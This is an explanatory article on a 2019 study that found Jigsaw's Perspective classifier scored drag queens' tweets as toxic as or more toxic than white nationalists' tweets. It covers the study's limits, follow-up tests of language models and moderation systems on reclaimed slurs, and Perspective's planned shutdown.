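The three researchers collected more than 114,000 English-language tweets. Most came from former contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race*, an American television contest for drag queens. The rest came from far-right figures and other well-known people, for comparison. The researchers scored the tweets with Perspective and averaged the scores for each account.

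| Accounts | Average toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Drag queens | 16.68% to 37.81%, depending on the account |
| White nationalists | 21.30% to 28.87%, depending on the account |
| Donald Trump | 21.84% |

The two ranges overlap. The highest-scoring drag queen averaged about nine points more than the highest-scoring white nationalist, but the lowest-scoring drag queen averaged less than any of the white nationalists. The article's claim is therefore limited to "a significant number" of drag queens' accounts. The ranges do not support the stronger claim that drag queens as a group scored worse.

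The researchers also tested single words, and Perspective gave "gay" a toxicity score of 76.10 percent, though the word is not rude by itself. The likely cause is the training data. People often use "gay" as an insult in comment sections, so software trained on those comments learns to associate the word with insults. Jigsaw had already found the same fault in its own early evaluations, published in 2018, which showed that Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic.

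### Two tweets and a filter

The best-known evidence in the study is a pair of tweets. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 95.98 percent to one in which the drag queen Mayhem Miller identified as black, gay, a man and a drag queen, and told anyone for whom that was not enough to fuck off. It gave 21.7 percent to one in which the far-right podcaster Stefan Molyneux claimed that the major races differ in brain volume and average IQ.

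A site that hid every tweet scoring above 80 percent would hide Miller's tweet and show Molyneux's. A threshold low enough to hide Molyneux's tweet would still hide Miller's, and probably a good part of ordinary conversation too, since Trump's account averaged about the same score as Molyneux's tweet.

By Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, though, Perspective was arguably right about both tweets, since Miller's was rude and told some readers to leave, while Molyneux's was calm. Toxicity in this sense differs from hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, and Hartmann and colleagues criticise researchers who used the toxicity score as if it measured hate. The two tweets are therefore better evidence that Perspective was a poor tool for finding racism than that it misjudged rudeness. Miller's tweet isn't mock impoliteness either, because the insult was sincere and aimed at bigots.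 The score for the word "gay" is stronger evidence of bias, because the word isn't rude by any definition.

The researchers then tested Tune, an experimental browser plug-in from Jigsaw that people could install to hide comments based on Perspective's scores. Users chose how much to hide. Tune hid 3,925 of the drag queens' tweets, which the article gives as 3.7 percent. That percentage most likely refers to the drag queens' tweets alone, because it implies a total of about 106,000, whereas 3,925 would be 3.4 percent of 114,000 tweets.

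That is about one tweet in 27, hidden only from readers who had installed Tune. Some of the hidden tweets may have been real insults. To measure bias from this figure, one would also need to know how many of them were harmless and what share of the far-right tweets Tune hid at the same setting.

### How far the evidence goes

If the drag queens wrote about 106,000 of the tweets, all the other accounts together wrote only some 7,000 to 10,000. The far-right group was small, so one unusually polite or foul-mouthed member could shift its range. White nationalists with a large public following also have reason to watch their language, because they want to look respectable and stay on the platform. Anonymous accounts that constantly post slurs would probably have scored much higher.

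The drag queens were also unusual because they are entertainers, and sharp insults are part of the act on *Drag Race*. Other research suggests that the problem affects others too. In USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024), Rebecca Dorn reports that tweets by non-binary users were more likely to be misclassified as toxic, and that scores rose as a gender group's representation fell.

An account's average score does not show how many of its tweets a filter would hide. If an account has 100 tweets, 25 scored at 95 percent and 75 at 10 percent, its average is about 31 percent, and a filter set at 80 percent hides a quarter of them. Another account whose tweets all score 31 percent has the same average, but the filter hides none of them. Oliva and his two co-authors partly address this problem by also reading individual tweets. They found cases in which Perspective had failed to recognise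 that a conventionally offensive word meant something else in LGBTQ speech. These readings explain the high scores as averages cannot, but they depend on the three researchers' judgement of what a tweet meant.

Bias is easier to isolate by changing one word in a sentence and keeping the rest. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, scored pairs of sentences such as "Being Black is fun" and "Being White is fun". In this example, the first averaged 0.31 across the services and the second 0.33. The drag queens' and white nationalists' tweets, by contrast, differed in topic, tone and swearing, so a gap between their average scores cannot show how much each contributed.

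The test covered only English and only the 2019 version of Perspective. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change, and retraining could change scores substantially. When other researchers rescored a widely used set of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The drag queens' average scores might have been quite different a few years later, either higher or lower.

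#### Who finds a slur offensive

The study treats LGBTQ people as victims of an oversensitive filter, but many of them want a sensitive one. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ respondents were more likely than others to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan as toxic. This is compatible with mock impoliteness, because most random comments are not jokes between friends, and people who have often been harassed may recognise hostility sooner. But it means that simply making filters more lenient would leave some of the people Oliva wanted to protect worse off.

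Members of a group also disagree about particular posts. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) took three slurs and, for each, asked members of the community it targets to judge 100 posts. For the anti-gay slur that begins with f, agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Only 21 annotators completed tasks, and the researchers recruited them through networks in AI research, so we can infer little about the wider population from the exact figure. Still, such low agreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that a slur has one meaning inside the community, which outsiders miss.

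The same experiment supports Oliva on another point. The annotators said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. For the f-word and the n-word, Perspective's scores were closer to their answers for authors outside the group, so in effect it scored reclaimed slurs as though outsiders had written them.

### Scores mistaken for bans

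The study measured Perspective's scores, not what Twitter removed, and its wording reflects that limit. The title refers to "risks", and the abstract states that such tools "may" reinforce harmful biases.

Platforms' actions against the far-right accounts ran counter to the scores. Dias Oliva and colleagues cite news reports from 2020 that YouTube had banned Molyneux, David Duke and Richard Spencer for hate speech, and that Twitter had permanently banned Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader. People as well as software enforce rules on hate speech, and those rules do not depend on whether a post is rude. Social Media Lab's *Toxicity Analysis of a Twitter Thread* scored 298,172 replies to Trump's announcement that he had Covid-19. Tweets that Twitter had blocked scored higher on average than the rest, but posting toxic tweets had no clear connection to having an account suspended.

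Some later writers overlooked the difference. Leiden Science Magazine's *AI* cites the study for the statement that drag queens are "the most-banned demographic on Twitter", although nobody had counted the bans. The headline of Leiden University's *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020) presents a difference in scores as a difference in audience. Even Hartmann and colleagues, who are careful elsewhere, cite the study as evidence that reclaimed slurs "are over-moderated". The article supports the conditional claim that a platform removing posts based on these scores would silence some drag queens and leave some racists alone.

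Other citations are more accurate. Suzor and Nelson (2024), in *GPT4 v the Oversight Board*, cite the study for the point that classifiers are better at detecting explicit abuse than at interpreting context. The show notes for Oliva's interview on Decoding Hate list it beside two papers on racial bias in hate speech detection. One of them, by Maarten Sap and colleagues, is among the studies showing that classifiers disproportionately flag African-American English.

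### Jigsaw's response and the end of Perspective

Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw acknowledged the problem and promised experiments. Jigsaw had already published Perspective's fault with identity words the year before the test, and it then ran a public competition to reduce it. Hartmann and colleagues call that openness rare among commercial providers, and they warn that Perspective looks worse than its rivals partly because outsiders could inspect it. However, Jigsaw did not document who its labellers were, so outsiders cannot tell whether the labellers, their instructions or the choice of comments caused the bias.

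According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and fewer people want a separate tool for this task. The notice does not mention Tune, but the plug-in took its scores from Perspective and cannot work as designed without it.

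After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rerun the 2019 test, even on a later version. Hartmann and colleagues have saved the tool's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets and asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the labelling guidelines.

Some of Perspective's errors may persist in language models after the tool itself is gone. Developers, including Google and DeepMind, used it to remove toxic text from their models' training data. If it overrated the toxicity of tweets like Darienne Lake's, the filtering also removed harmless LGBTQ speech, leaving the models fewer examples of how drag queens talk. Researchers then used Perspective to evaluate some of those models, but a test with the same bias as the filter will not reveal what the models failed to learn.

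### Newer classifiers and language models

Nicolas Suzor and Lucinda Nelson reused the study's examples to test newer systems. As the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society's *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators* explains, the article supplies ten harmless tweets that Perspective had wrongly flagged and ten hateful but politely worded ones that it had missed. With instructions to reason step by step, the language models did well in the results that Suzor and Nelson published:

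| Model | Accuracy on the study's examples |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% |

With 20 tweets, each one is worth five percentage points, so the order of the models means little. The tweets had also been in print for years and may have been in the models' training data. Part of the improvement probably comes from the instructions, which used a definition of hate speech that takes systemic discrimination into account, whereas Perspective measured rudeness. Language models still have a real advantage here, because a platform can change the definition by rewriting a paragraph instead of relabelling millions of comments.

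A larger test gave much worse results. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether four general language models and four moderation systems from companies and research groups could tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones, with Perspective as a baseline. They used the 300 posts from the earlier annotation project. Agreement with the annotators' majority ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better than that, after the researchers added definitions to their instructions. Perspective was near the bottom. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its makers designed it to check requests to chatbots.

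Language models are probably better now than these numbers suggest. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the other general models in the test were small and about the same age, and none comes close to the strongest models of late 2026. The human labels are also an unreliable standard. The annotators barely agreed with each other, so no system could closely match their majority judgment, and they had to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a platform often does not know.

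Even so, platforms may well be running cheap, older models on billions of posts, and their choice of supplier matters. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including Perspective, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences and found that the systems could give the same sentence markedly different hate speech ratings.

Chance and Chang also added a line to the hate speech policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model then flagged fewer reclaimed slurs, and its combined score for finding them rose from 0.45 to 0.64 out of 1. But its estimated likelihood that a post broke the rules fell for derogatory posts too, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. The model had become less likely to flag slurs in general, but no better at distinguishing the two uses.
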